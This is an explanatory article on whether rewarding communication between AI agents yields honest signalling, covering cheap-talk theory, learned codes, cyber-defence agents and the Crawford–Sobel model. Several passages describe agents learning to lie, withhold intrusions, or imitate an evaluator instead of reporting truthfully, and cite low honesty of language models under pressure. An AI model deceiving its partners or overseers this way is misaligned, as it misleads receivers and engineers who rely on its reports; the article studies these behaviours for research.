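# Rewarding honest communication between AI agents, and whether it produces truthful signalling

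## What makes a message between agents honest, accurate or informative

Groups of AI agents divide up work and information, so they have to send each other messages. In a computer network, one program may monitor a machine for signs of intrusion while another decides whether to disconnect it. In a market, one program may hold the lowest price a seller will accept while another makes offers for the buyer. Research on honest communication between agents examines how training affects such messages. The basic question is whether agents will learn to tell each other the truth if they hold different pieces of information and earn a reward only when they pool them.

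*Learning what you know from collaborative self-play* (2025) describes a set-up of this kind with language models, the systems behind chatbots. A small group of models, each with a different search tool, answers factual questions together. To do well, a model has to judge when its own memory is reliable and express uncertainty when a confident reply would mislead the others. The designers expect the models to learn these skills by pursuing the shared goal, without training examples for each skill.

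The sender is the agent that writes a message, and the receiver is the agent that reads it and acts. The state is the fact that the sender can observe and the receiver needs, such as whether an intruder has compromised a host (a machine on the network). Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing messages and actions. A programmer can set the policy by hand, or the agent can learn it through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when higher reward has followed it.

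In the simplest case, the channel between the agents is cheap talk, which means that sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's reward, the message is not binding, and the receiver cannot check it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes this as giving each agent a second output that enters no reward term and is passed to the other agents at the next step. A message can then affect the sender's reward only by changing what the receiver does, so the sender's incentive to be honest depends largely on what it wants the receiver to do.

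### Properties that a message can have separately

People use "truthful" loosely for several different things. With a host that may or may not be compromised, they come apart as follows.

- An accurate message has stated content that matches the state. The sender writes "compromised", and the host is compromised.
- An honest message says what the sender believes, rightly or wrongly. The scanner misses an intruder, and the sender writes "clean" in good faith.
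- An informative message lets the receiver narrow down the state, whatever the words literally mean. A sender that writes "blue" about compromised hosts and about no others is informative.
- A precise message narrows the state down a long way. "The intruder has the administrator's password" is more precise than "something is wrong", and both may be accurate.
- A lie states what the sender believes to be false, with the aim that the receiver accept it. The sender sees the intruder and writes "clean".
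- Withholding leaves out what the sender knows without stating anything false. The sender sees the intruder and writes "scan finished".

Truthful signalling is the standing policy of sending honest messages, including in the states where honesty is inconvenient.

The literature does not use these words uniformly. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if what it asserts is true. Truthful signalling is therefore closer to their honesty than to their truthfulness. They prefer to set standards for truthfulness, partly because an inspector can compare a statement with the world without first deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. They also see a loophole in honesty checks, because an honest system has an incentive to believe a falsehood if asserting it earns reward. For example, an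 agent on a network that gains from reporting "clean" could learn not to scan too closely, and its reports would then be honest but contain little information.

Accuracy has the opposite drawback, since an agent may not know enough to be accurate. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes, and a truthful answer as the correct one. Suppose that one host in five is compromised, and that a scanner catches nine intrusions in ten and never raises a false alarm. After an empty scan, the probability of an intruder is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, so the honest report is "clean", which is wrong one time in 41. The gap between honest and truthful answers shrinks as the agent learns more, and Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments an agent with enough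 capability and enough information gives honest answers that are also true. That result is the main reason to hope that rewarding accuracy will produce honesty.

To judge whether a message is honest, we have to compare it with what the sender believes. If a simple sender sees the state directly, its observation can stand in for its belief. A language model's beliefs are harder to identify. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Researchers can sometimes also look for beliefs in a model's internal workings. Where they have no such insight, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined". This seems right, because an observer who sees only a false message cannot tell a lie from a mistake.

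Models that know more are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 language models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty under pressure. Accuracy here refers to what a model believes, not what it says. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may not follow the pattern.

### A compromised host, under two rewards

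A small example shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose a host is compromised with probability 0.2. The sender sees whether it is, but the receiver does not. The receiver must either isolate the host, which is correct if it is compromised, or leave it running, which is correct if it is clean. With no message, the receiver does best to leave the host running every time, which is correct 80% of the time.

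Suppose a sender and a receiver have a shared reward, meaning that both get 1 if the receiver acts correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the sender reports what it sees and the receiver acts on the report, every action is correct. A false report would reduce both agents' rewards equally, so the sender has no reason to make one.

In a variant of this example, only the sender's reward changes, so that it earns 1 whenever the host stays up, whether or not the host is compromised. If the receiver trusts the sender, an honest sender would earn 0.8 on average and one that always writes "clean" would earn 1, so training pushes the sender towards always writing "clean". The message then gives the receiver no information, because the probability of a compromise after reading it is still 0.2. The receiver leaves the host running and is right 80% of the time, as it would be without a sender.

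Other possible policies in the same situation show that the properties of a message depend little on one another. The last column assumes that the receiver has learned the sender's pattern and chooses the best action it can.

| Sender's policy | Accurate messages, read as English | What the receiver learns | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it sees | 100% | The state | 100% |
| Swaps the words "clean" and "compromised" | 0% | The state | 100% |
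| Always writes "clean" | 80% | Nothing | 80% |
| Writes "clean" for clean hosts, otherwise stays silent | 100% of those sent | The state, from the silence | 100% |
| Always stays silent | None sent | Nothing | 80% |

The sender that always writes "clean" is accurate four times in five, but its messages give the receiver no information. The receiver never makes a mistake with the sender that swaps the words, even though every message is inaccurate. Withholding is harmless in the fourth row only because the sender is silent for just one reason. If it also fell silent whenever the connection dropped, the receiver would again have to guess.

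A shared reward allows honest reports but doesn't guarantee them. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender gains nothing by making them meaningful, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to meaningless messages. Game theorists call this babbling. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a training run that ends with an unused channel has still reached an equilibrium (a situation in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone), but a bad one.

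The uptime-seeking sender doesn't always benefit from lying. On most real networks, one of the receiver's errors would be worse than the other. Suppose 20% of hosts are compromised, and the receiver loses 5 points for leaving a compromised host running and 1 point for isolating a clean one. Without information, its expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1 if it leaves a host running and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it isolates the host. A receiver that learns nothing from "clean" therefore isolates every host, and the sender's reward falls to zero. If the sender were honest and the receiver believed it, the host would stay up 80% of the time. Both agents would prefer that outcome, but they can't sustain it, because once the receiver trusts the reports, the sender gains by writing "clean" about a compromised host. Checks, penalties and reputations are attempts to solve this problem.

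### Learned codes and English

Something similar to the word swap in the table happens routinely when small neural networks learn to communicate from scratch. Their symbols start with no meaning, and in training the agents settle on a learned code, a link between messages and states that need not follow any ordinary language. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which a sender and receiver share a reward and have two equally likely states and two symbols. Both earn 0.5 on average without the channel and 1 with it. Exchanging the two symbols gives a code that works equally well, so separate training runs will generally produce incompatible codes.

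A symbol cannot be true or false until the agents have settled on a code. After that, a lie can only be a departure from the pattern the receiver relies on. If the sender departs from it every time, the pattern changes, and soon there is no convention left to break. For learned codes, it is therefore sensible to ask first whether the messages are informative, and to ask about honesty when the sender could gain by occasionally breaking the code.

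Language models start with words that already have meanings. If an agent reports that a compromised host is "clean", the report is false whether or not the receiver believes it, and an engineer reading the log can see that it is false. The definitions in Evans and colleagues are for systems with a general command of natural language, and Friedl and colleagues also assume that the questioner and the agent share a language. That assumption can fail even when the agents write in English. Agents that train together for long enough could start to use ordinary words in a private sense. Their messages would then inform the receiver but mislead the engineer. An auditor has to ask who the intended reader is before deciding whether anyone has been deceived.

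### Honesty that pays and honesty that persists

Agents that are honest when honesty earns the most reward may not stay honest when a lie would earn more. The shared-reward version of the host example is evidence only about the first situation. Under the shared reward, a sender whose policy is to report what it sees and a sender whose policy is to write whatever earns the most would send identical messages. If senders were rewarded for uptime instead, only the one that reports what it sees would still write "compromised".

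Whether an agent counts as staying honest after its reward changes also depends on whether training continues. If it does, the new reward will reshape the policy, and there is little reason to expect the agent to stay honest unless something protects that honesty. If training has stopped, a small network whose inputs include nothing about its own reward will keep reporting as before, but only because it can't respond to the change, which hardly counts as honesty. A language model is a more serious test because its instructions can mention a commission or a sales target, and its messages can change immediately without further training.

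Ren and colleagues put 30 language models in situations where honesty conflicted with some other objective. No model they report was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The models are now old and were writing to or for people rather than other agents, so the figure is a poor guide to how a current team of agents would behave. It is still a reason not to assume that a model that is honest in easy conditions will stay honest in harder ones.

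There is a theoretical reason for the same caution. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer's verdicts as feedback. Even if every verdict in training is right, the agent could fit the feedback equally well by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would conclude. The two policies differ on code whose flaws the engineer cannot spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favour any agent among equally capable ones, and the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training conditions, the method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Honesty is therefore not guaranteed under these conditions, but the theorem does not establish how often training produces the imitator, and real training methods may well favour some capable agents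 over others, for better or worse. On a network, an imitator would report every intrusion that a later inspection would confirm, and write "clean" about the ones that no inspection would find.

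## Learning to send messages for a shared reward, with agents that defend a network

Agents that share a reward have no motive to mislead each other, but if they start without a common code, they often never progress beyond babbling, in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem because neither agent benefits until both change their behaviour in matching ways.

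Trial and error can discourage a sender from using a good message. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that a sender that happens on a useful message gets no reward if the receiver misreads it, and then becomes less likely to send it again.

A slight regularity in the messages is often not enough to get the agents communicating, as Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the receiver has one clearly best action without messages, it should keep ignoring messages that are close to random. Take the network in which one host in five is compromised and the receiver earns 1 for each correct action. Suppose the sender happens to write "1" for about 70% of compromised hosts and 30% of clean ones. A "1" then raises the probability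 of a compromise from 20% to 37%, which is still less than half, so the receiver does best to leave the host running whatever the message. The receiver gains from acting on a "1" only if the sender is more than four times as likely to write it for a compromised host as for a clean one. Training methods also commonly reward some randomness so that agents keep trying new things, and this pushes the messages back towards noise.

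### Passing the receiver's errors back to the sender

Foerster and colleagues got round the problem by changing what the agents exchange during training. Their method, Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), is ten years old, but some work on network defence still builds on it. Each agent is a neural network with two outputs, a message and an estimate of the reward each possible action would bring.

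1. In training, the sender's message is a real number, such as 1.7. The system adds random noise to it and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1.
2. The receiver's network takes this number as an input, together with its own observation, and estimates the value of each action.
3. After the receiver acts, the system compares the estimate with the reward that followed.
4. The system calculates how the error would change if each input were slightly different. One of those inputs is the message, so the calculation shows whether a higher or a lower number would have reduced the error. This quantity is the gradient.
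5. The gradient passes back through the channel into the sender's network, and the system adjusts the sender's weights so that it sends a better number next time.
6. In use, the agents run separately and no gradients pass between them. The sender transmits 1 if its number is above zero and 0 otherwise.

The noise in the first step prepares the agents for the last step, when messages are rounded to a bit. Without noise, a sender could encode information in the difference between 0.31 and 0.32, which rounding would destroy. Noise obscures such small differences, so the messages gather at the two ends of the range, and rounding them loses little information. Foerster and colleagues found that the noise was essential for successful training.

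The gradient helps because it gives the sender more information than the reward does. For example, suppose the sender and receiver each see a different random bit, and the receiver's action earns +1 or −1 depending on both bits. Before the agents have a code, every message earns zero on average, so a sender that learns only from reward can't learn which message to send. The gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did in each round, so the corrections from winning and losing rounds don't cancel out.

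In one test, the agents played prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a light on or off. One of them has to announce when everybody has been in the room, and a wrong announcement loses the game. All the methods solved the puzzle with three prisoners. With four, each agent has 4^88,572 possible policies. DIAL did best there when all the agents used the same network weights, and agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents with no channel. In another test, each agent had to identify a handwritten digit that only its partner could see, and the partner could send one bit per step. The DIAL agents worked out a binary code for the digits, while the trial-and-error learners failed.

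We can learn little from these results about honesty between independent agents. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, observes that continuous messages turn a group of agents into one large network, and so treats the restriction to discrete symbols as what makes such a simulation genuinely multi-agent. In DIAL, the receiver's error directly shapes the sender's weights, so during training the sender has no interests separate from the receiver's. This method suits a team of defenders that one organisation trains together, but not a buyer and a seller, whose owners are unlikely to give each other access to their networks.

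### Rewarding messages that vary and receivers that react

Eccles and colleagues kept their agents separate and instead added two terms to the training objective. Other researchers had used similar quantities to measure whether agents were communicating.

The sender's term rewards messages that depend on what the sender has observed. It builds on the mutual information between the message *m* and the sender's history *x*:

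I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when the sender uses all its symbols about equally often, and the second is small when its message can be predicted from what it has seen. Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues trained the sender towards a moderate level of randomness given its history, typically about half the maximum.

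The receiver's term rewards it for reacting to messages. The system calculates the probability of each action the receiver could take, first with the messages and then with them blanked out, and rewards the total difference between the two sets of probabilities.

Neither term measures how well the agents do the task. A defender could satisfy the sender's term by reporting whether its last scan took an odd number of seconds, and a receiver could satisfy its own term by isolating hosts in response. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies that do well on these terms earn little reward. The terms serve only to break the deadlock, after which the shared reward can favour a useful code over a useless one.

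They tried the terms in two games. In the first, each agent sees a handwritten digit and the receiver has to name the sum. In the second, one agent can easily find a treasure but can't reach it, while its partner can reach it but has to search four tunnels. The table gives the share of 50 training runs in which the agents found a helpful way to communicate.

| Terms added to the shared reward | Adding digits | Treasure hunt |
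|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Receiver reacts to messages | 88% | 64% |
| Sender's messages depend on what it saw | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, but this never worked in 50 runs of the digit game. Their explanation is that the messages that influence a receiver most may have nothing to do with what the sender sees. A sender can therefore earn this reward without informing the receiver.

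Unlike most work on network defence, this study compared the messages with the state. In a typical treasure-hunt run, one of the five symbols meant roughly "rightmost tunnel", and when the sender used it, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. The other symbols were much vaguer. Many pairs settled for a similar code, in which the sender reported on a single tunnel and left its partner to search the rest.

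The researchers then replaced the sender's messages with one constant symbol. In the typical run, the receiver reached the tunnel that the symbol indicated after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 with the real messages. This confirms that the receiver was using the messages, and shows that it would follow a message even when the message had no connection with the treasure. Its only partner in training had shared its reward, so it had no incentive to learn to distrust messages. Eccles and colleagues tested only fully cooperative games, and they warn that both terms could make an agent easier to exploit where interests conflict.

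### Learning when to stay silent

Agents on a busy network also have to learn when a message is worth sending. *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) builds on IC3Net, an earlier method that gives each agent a gate, a small neural network that decides at every step whether to share information. Each agent trains its gate by trial and error on its own reward. In a competitive version of a hunting game, predators learned to stop communicating once they had reached the prey. So when agents have separate rewards, they can learn to use the gate to withhold information as well as to save bandwidth.

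Kaman replaces the learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent represents its belief about the situation as a set of probabilities, and one agent sends a message to another only if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a threshold. On a small grid with five predators, the learned gate did slightly better, with a success rate of 88.6% against at most 87.4% for the rule. On a larger grid with ten predators, the rule reached 42% with the best of four thresholds and 28% with the lowest, against 31% for the learned gate. This is modest evidence for the rule, since Kaman ran each setting only five times and chose the best threshold on the same task.

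### Defenders with one-bit messages

*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) applied DIAL to an office network simulated in the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), where software agents attack and defend computers. The network has three subnets (sections), called User, Enterprise and Operational, with one defender in each. A scripted attacker starts among the users' machines and moves towards the Operational server, which provides a service that the whole network needs.

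A defender sees only its own subnet. For each host, two bits record recent suspicious activity such as a port scan (a search for ways in), and two more record the host's apparent condition. Monitoring happens automatically but misses some attacks. The defender can analyse or restore a host, remove a malicious process, or block traffic from another subnet.

All rewards are penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

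- An intruder with full control of a host costs 0.1 in the User subnet, 1 in the Enterprise or Operational subnet, and 10 on the Operational server.
- An unnecessary "remove" or "analyse" costs 0.5.
- Each "block" costs 1, because it disrupts ordinary traffic.
- A "restore" costs an amount that depends on the importance of the host.

The defenders send one another one-bit messages. During training, each message is a real number, as in the original method, and after training the system converts it to 0 or 1. A defender doesn't have to send anything when the value is 0, so it chooses between sending an alarm and staying silent. This saves bandwidth, but a receiver can't distinguish a subnet with nothing to report from a broken connection.

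Contractor and colleagues made an important change, which they call strategic action unmasking. Analysing a host uses a lot of resources, so a defender may normally do it only after detecting a threat in its own subnet. Under the new rule, a defender may also analyse a host after receiving a message from another defender. Any message has this effect, because the agents have not yet learned what their messages mean.

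They compared DIAL with QMIX, an established method that trains a team using information about the state of the whole network. The table shows the average score in each game and its standard deviation.

| Game | DIAL, one-bit messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, monitoring detects 95% of threats | −4.9 ± 1.4 | −4.2 ± 1.1 |
| Simple, monitoring detects 50% | −8.2 ± 1.5 | −7.3 ± 1.2 |
| Simple, 50%, messages unlock "analyse" | −6.4 ± 0.9 | −7.1 ± 1.3 |
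| Small network, with "block" and the unlocking rule | −3.6 ± 0.8 | −7.8 ± 1.2 |
| The same, with ordinary users causing false alarms | −18.4 ± 1.8 | −32.7 ± 2.3 |
| Large network, with "block" and the unlocking rule | −26.4 ± 1.5 | −43.4 ± 4.6 |

Results in the simple games are mixed, and every difference is smaller than the standard deviations. DIAL scores clearly higher in the three harder games. On the large network, its lead of 17 points is nearly twice the penalty for losing the Operational server.

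It is less clear that the information in the messages produced the gap, because a message also allows the receiver to analyse. A sender that transmitted 1 at every step would convey no information, but it would keep "analyse" available to the other defenders, which could then find intruders that monitoring had missed. The standard version of QMIX has no message channel, so its agents presumably lacked this extra route to "analyse". Contractor and colleagues don't report a run with constant messages or with the channel switched off, either of which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

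Two other findings by Contractor and colleagues fit the permission explanation. First, giving the agents more bits did not improve results. They conclude that agents don't need most information about the wider network once they communicate well. That may be right, but an agent also needs only one bit to unlock an action. Second, in the simple games, the agents sometimes used the bit to warn of threats such as port scans but never developed a consistent messaging strategy, yet DIAL still scored better with the unlocking rule (−6.4) than without it (−8.2).

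The penalties also give the team a reason to raise alarms that are usually false. Suppose an alarm leads the receiver to analyse the Operational server, which prevents one penalty of 10 if there is an intruder and incurs a penalty of 0.5 if there isn't. Alarms then increase the team's expected reward as long as more than one in 21 is right. For a host in the User subnet, where the penalty for an intruder is 0.1, more than five in six would have to be right. If "1" means "there is an intruder", the best sender would often be asserting something very unlikely given its observations. If it means "worth a look", the sender is behaving sensibly and the receiver is not misled, though an engineer reading the log might be.

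### Different kinds of defender

*Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah, 2026) tested a newer method, CommFormer, on the same simulator. CommFormer learns how the agents should act and, at the same time, which agents should have a channel to which others, up to a set number of channels. With two similar defenders and six hosts, it had an average score of −6.54 during training, against −7.9 for DIAL, and settled on a good policy nearly four times faster. The standard deviations were 5.11 and 14.39 respectively, so the speed and steadiness of learning are more impressive than the difference in score.

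Popa and colleagues then added a firewall agent, which can only block traffic and sees only what is currently blocked. The average fell to −9.18. This agent is a good test of communication because it can't detect an intrusion itself. In the episode logs, a subnet defender detected a scan and alerted the firewall agent, which then blocked the subnet. In a further version with one defender per host, agents analysed and restored machines based on other agents' observations, though training became unstable later on.

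These examples suggest that useful information reached the firewall agent, but it may not have come from the messages. CommFormer chooses the agents' actions one after another and feeds each choice into the next, so an agent can also respond to what its teammates are about to do. The attacker also follows a rigid script, so a firewall agent could learn roughly when to expect it.

CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition built on CybORG, is a larger test. Five defenders protect seven zones against a team of attackers, and each defender may broadcast eight bits per step, whose meaning the organisers leave open. All the defenders share one reward, although each guards a different part of the network. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, note that an agent therefore often receives penalties that have nothing to do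 with its own actions. This makes learning to act harder, and it must make learning to send messages harder still, because messages affect the reward only through what another agent does.

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, avoided the problem by writing the code themselves.

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | One bit for each defender's network: 1 if the sender has detected malicious activity coming from it |
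| 5 and 6 | Worst problem in the sender's own network: 00 none, 01 a scan or remote exploit, 10 an intruder with a user's access, 11 an intruder with an administrator's access |
| 7 | 1 if the sender is still busy with an earlier action |

A defender would broadcast 10000100 if it detected an attack coming from network 0, found an intruder with user-level access in its own network and was free to act. Such a message is true or false from the first step, unlike a symbol in a learned code.

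Castro and colleagues tried the code with language models and with defenders trained by reinforcement learning. The language models received instructions and examples but no training on the reward. Against a range of attackers, an all-trained team averaged −493 and an all-language-model team averaged −2,547. The researchers ran only two episodes per experiment, and the language model, GPT-4o-mini, is far behind current ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of what language models could do today.

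A receiver can form a false belief from an accurate message, even when the agents have agreed on a code. A language model in a mixed team responded to warnings, for example by removing suspicious processes after another defender reported a compromise. But it sometimes misread the messages, attributing one to agent 4 when it had come from agent 3.

*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) goes further and doesn't let the sender choose the wording. The receiver chooses a subnet to ask about and an agent to ask. That agent picks one host in the subnet and returns an exact copy of its own record of that host. The sender therefore can't misstate what it observed, although the observation could be wrong. It still chooses which host to report on, so an agent with a reason to mislead could pick an unimportant one.

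Zhao and colleagues trained the attackers in CAGE 4 rather than the defenders, and included teams that could not communicate. How much communication helped depended heavily on the training method. With one method, the attackers scored 990 without messages, 1,941 with HiComm and 2,110 when every agent saw everything its teammates saw. With another, the corresponding scores were 1,436, 1,527 and 1,763, and a rival system with learned messages did better than HiComm, at 1,623.

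CAGE 4 scores need careful interpretation. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator ignores an instruction to a defender that is still busy, but still deducts a point from the team if the instruction was to restore a host. Deductions for restoring hosts made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders. Two identical copies of a policy could score up to 14.9 points apart on the same set of networks, solely because of randomness in their own choices.

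Comparing published scores would therefore be a misleading way to judge the eight-bit code. The released version of KEEP sends no messages, and it averaged −191 when Rice and colleagues tested it against the standard attacker. Castro and colleagues trained defenders using a version of KEEP with the code added, and these averaged −493. But they faced different attackers, were trained separately and played far fewer episodes, so the lower score doesn't show that the messages did harm.

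### Forty-five agents with a forum

Language models don't need to invent a code, so groups of them can start sharing findings immediately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

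With Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the units of text that a language model produces), or about ten flaws per million tokens. Independent agents using the same model found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's findings were elsewhere. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods seemed to need similar numbers of tokens per flaw, so the experiment doesn't establish that the forum made the search more efficient. The independent agents found only 12 of the group's 266 flaws.

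The agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. But they didn't have to rely on one another's work, and the arbiter could reject a false report before it counted. The group could therefore get good results even if a fair number of its messages were wrong.

Agents with a common task can also fail to say what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic describes no conflict of interest between the agents, so agents can withhold information without a motive for doing so.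 An agent may not realise that its information matters, or may drop the point once the others seem to agree.

### Whether anyone checked the messages

Neither of the two studies in which CybORG defenders learned their own messages reports how often those messages matched the state of the network. Contractor and colleagues describe warnings about port scans, and Popa and colleagues pick out exchanges from their logs. Such examples show that a defender can send an accurate warning, but not how often it raises a false alarm or stays silent during an intrusion.

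The check would not be difficult, because a simulator tracks which hosts the attacker controls. Researchers could compare every message, and every silence, with the true state and count the matches. Rice and colleagues already record the true state at each step for some of their tests, but they use it to judge how defenders restore hosts. For a learned code, researchers would first have to work out what each symbol means, as Eccles and colleagues did for the treasure hunt.

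Even a perfect record would be evidence of competence more than of honesty, because the defenders share a reward and so none gains by misleading the others. To test whether a defender would stay honest, researchers would have to give it something to gain from a false report. For instance, they could penalize only the User subnet's defender when a host there is restored, and penalize only the rest of the team when an intrusion spreads. That defender would then earn more reward by not reporting some of the intruders it finds, and its messages would show whether it had learned to do so.

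## What senders learn when they gain from exaggerating

Agents with separate rewards often still share many interests. Suppose a defender rates the severity of an intrusion in its subnet from 0 to 1, and a coordinator decides how large a response to send. Both want a larger response to a worse intrusion, but the defender always wants a slightly larger one than the coordinator does. A supplier's agent that forecasts demand for a shop is in a similar position if the supplier wants the shop to overstock slightly.

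The sender in these cases has a reason to exaggerate and the receiver has a reason to discount what it reads, but neither wants communication to break down. Economists study this problem with a model that Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and researchers still use the model as a benchmark for agents that learn.

### Why exact reports unravel

In the usual version of the model, the state *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees *x* and sends a message, which is cheap talk. The receiver then chooses an action *y*, and the payoffs are:

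- receiver: −(y − x)²
- sender: −(y − x − b)²

The receiver does best when its action equals the state, and the sender does best when the action exceeds the state by *b*, the bias. Because losses grow with the square of the error, an uncertain receiver should choose the probability-weighted average of the states that could have produced the message. With no message, it chooses 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

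Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the receiver takes every report literally. A sender that sees 0.4 wants an action of 0.5, so it reports 0.5. If the receiver works out that reports are 0.1 too high and starts subtracting 0.1, the sender has to report 0.6 to get the same action. Each correction leads to more exaggeration. Near the top of the scale the sender runs out of higher numbers, so different states end up with the same report, and no way of reporting that reveals every state can last.

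Vaguer messages can last because they give the sender no way to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the only messages are "low" and "high", and the receiver responds with actions of 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees a state of 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, but 0.65 is further above that than 0.15 is below it, so it sends "low". The higher the state, the higher the action the sender wants, so if "high" is worth sending in one state, it is worth sending in every higher state. The states that share a message therefore form an interval. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has this form when the sender is biased. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

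At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, or the boundary would move. The action it wants there must lie halfway between the two actions on offer, which are the midpoints of the two intervals. If the boundaries are a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on, this condition is

aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

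Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b, which must be less than 1, the length of the whole scale. The largest whole N that meets this condition is the largest possible number of intervals. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number, down to a single interval, which is babbling.

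With a bias of 0.1, the quantity 2N(N−1)b is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit. The upper interval is 0.4 longer than the lower one, which makes their lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and they meet at 0.3. The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent, as the condition requires. Within an interval of length L the receiver's expected loss is L²/12, so its overall loss is

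0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

compared with 0.083 without communication. The same calculation for other levels of bias gives the following results.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 1 (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.146 |

The sender also loses from this vagueness. With a bias of 0.1, it would lose only 0.01 per round if it reported every state exactly and the receiver believed it, but it loses 0.041 on average in the best equilibrium. Like the uptime-seeking sender on the compromised host, it would be better off if it could commit to honesty, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

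Garrido-Merchán concludes from the model that a wider channel won't produce a finer code, because the number of usable messages depends on the bias and not on the size of the channel. If agents with partly conflicting rewards end training with a coarse code, the training has not necessarily gone wrong. He also claims that an informative code will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. The model doesn't establish this, because it describes which codes would last if agents had already reached them, not what agents do as they learn.

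### A sender that learns from its reward

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that is a learning algorithm. Its example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests a price to a host, observes what the host charges and adjusts its later suggestions. The sender uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The main simulations use 21 messages and 21 states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

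1. The sender keeps a table with an estimate of the reward that each message brings in each state.
2. In each round it sees the state and picks a message, usually one with a high estimate. It experiments often at first and rarely later on, but about one message in a thousand always remains random.
3. The receiver knows the sender's current policy but can't tell which messages are experiments. It chooses the average state given the message.
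4. The sender moves its estimate for that message in that state 5% of the way towards the reward it has just received.

Calvano and colleagues assume a very capable receiver that always knows the current code. They show that their theoretical results also hold for a receiver that has to learn the code, provided it learns much faster than the sender.

They began with a sender and receiver that want the same thing, so the bias is zero. Babbling doesn't last in this setting. Suppose the sender uses one message slightly more often in state 0.9 than elsewhere. The receiver then responds to that message with an action slightly above 0.5. This makes the message more rewarding in state 0.9 and less rewarding in low states, so the sender uses it more selectively, and the receiver's response moves further up. The process can start because the receiver chooses from a continuous scale and so adjusts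 a little to any evidence. A receiver that could only isolate a host or leave it running would ignore evidence this weak.

Calvano and colleagues measure a code by the share of the possible surplus it achieves. The share is 0% if the receiver does no better than it would without messages and 100% if the receiver always learns the state. They prove that any code the sender settles on must achieve a minimum share, which is 98% with 21 states and approaches 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the share was between 98.0% and 99.5%.

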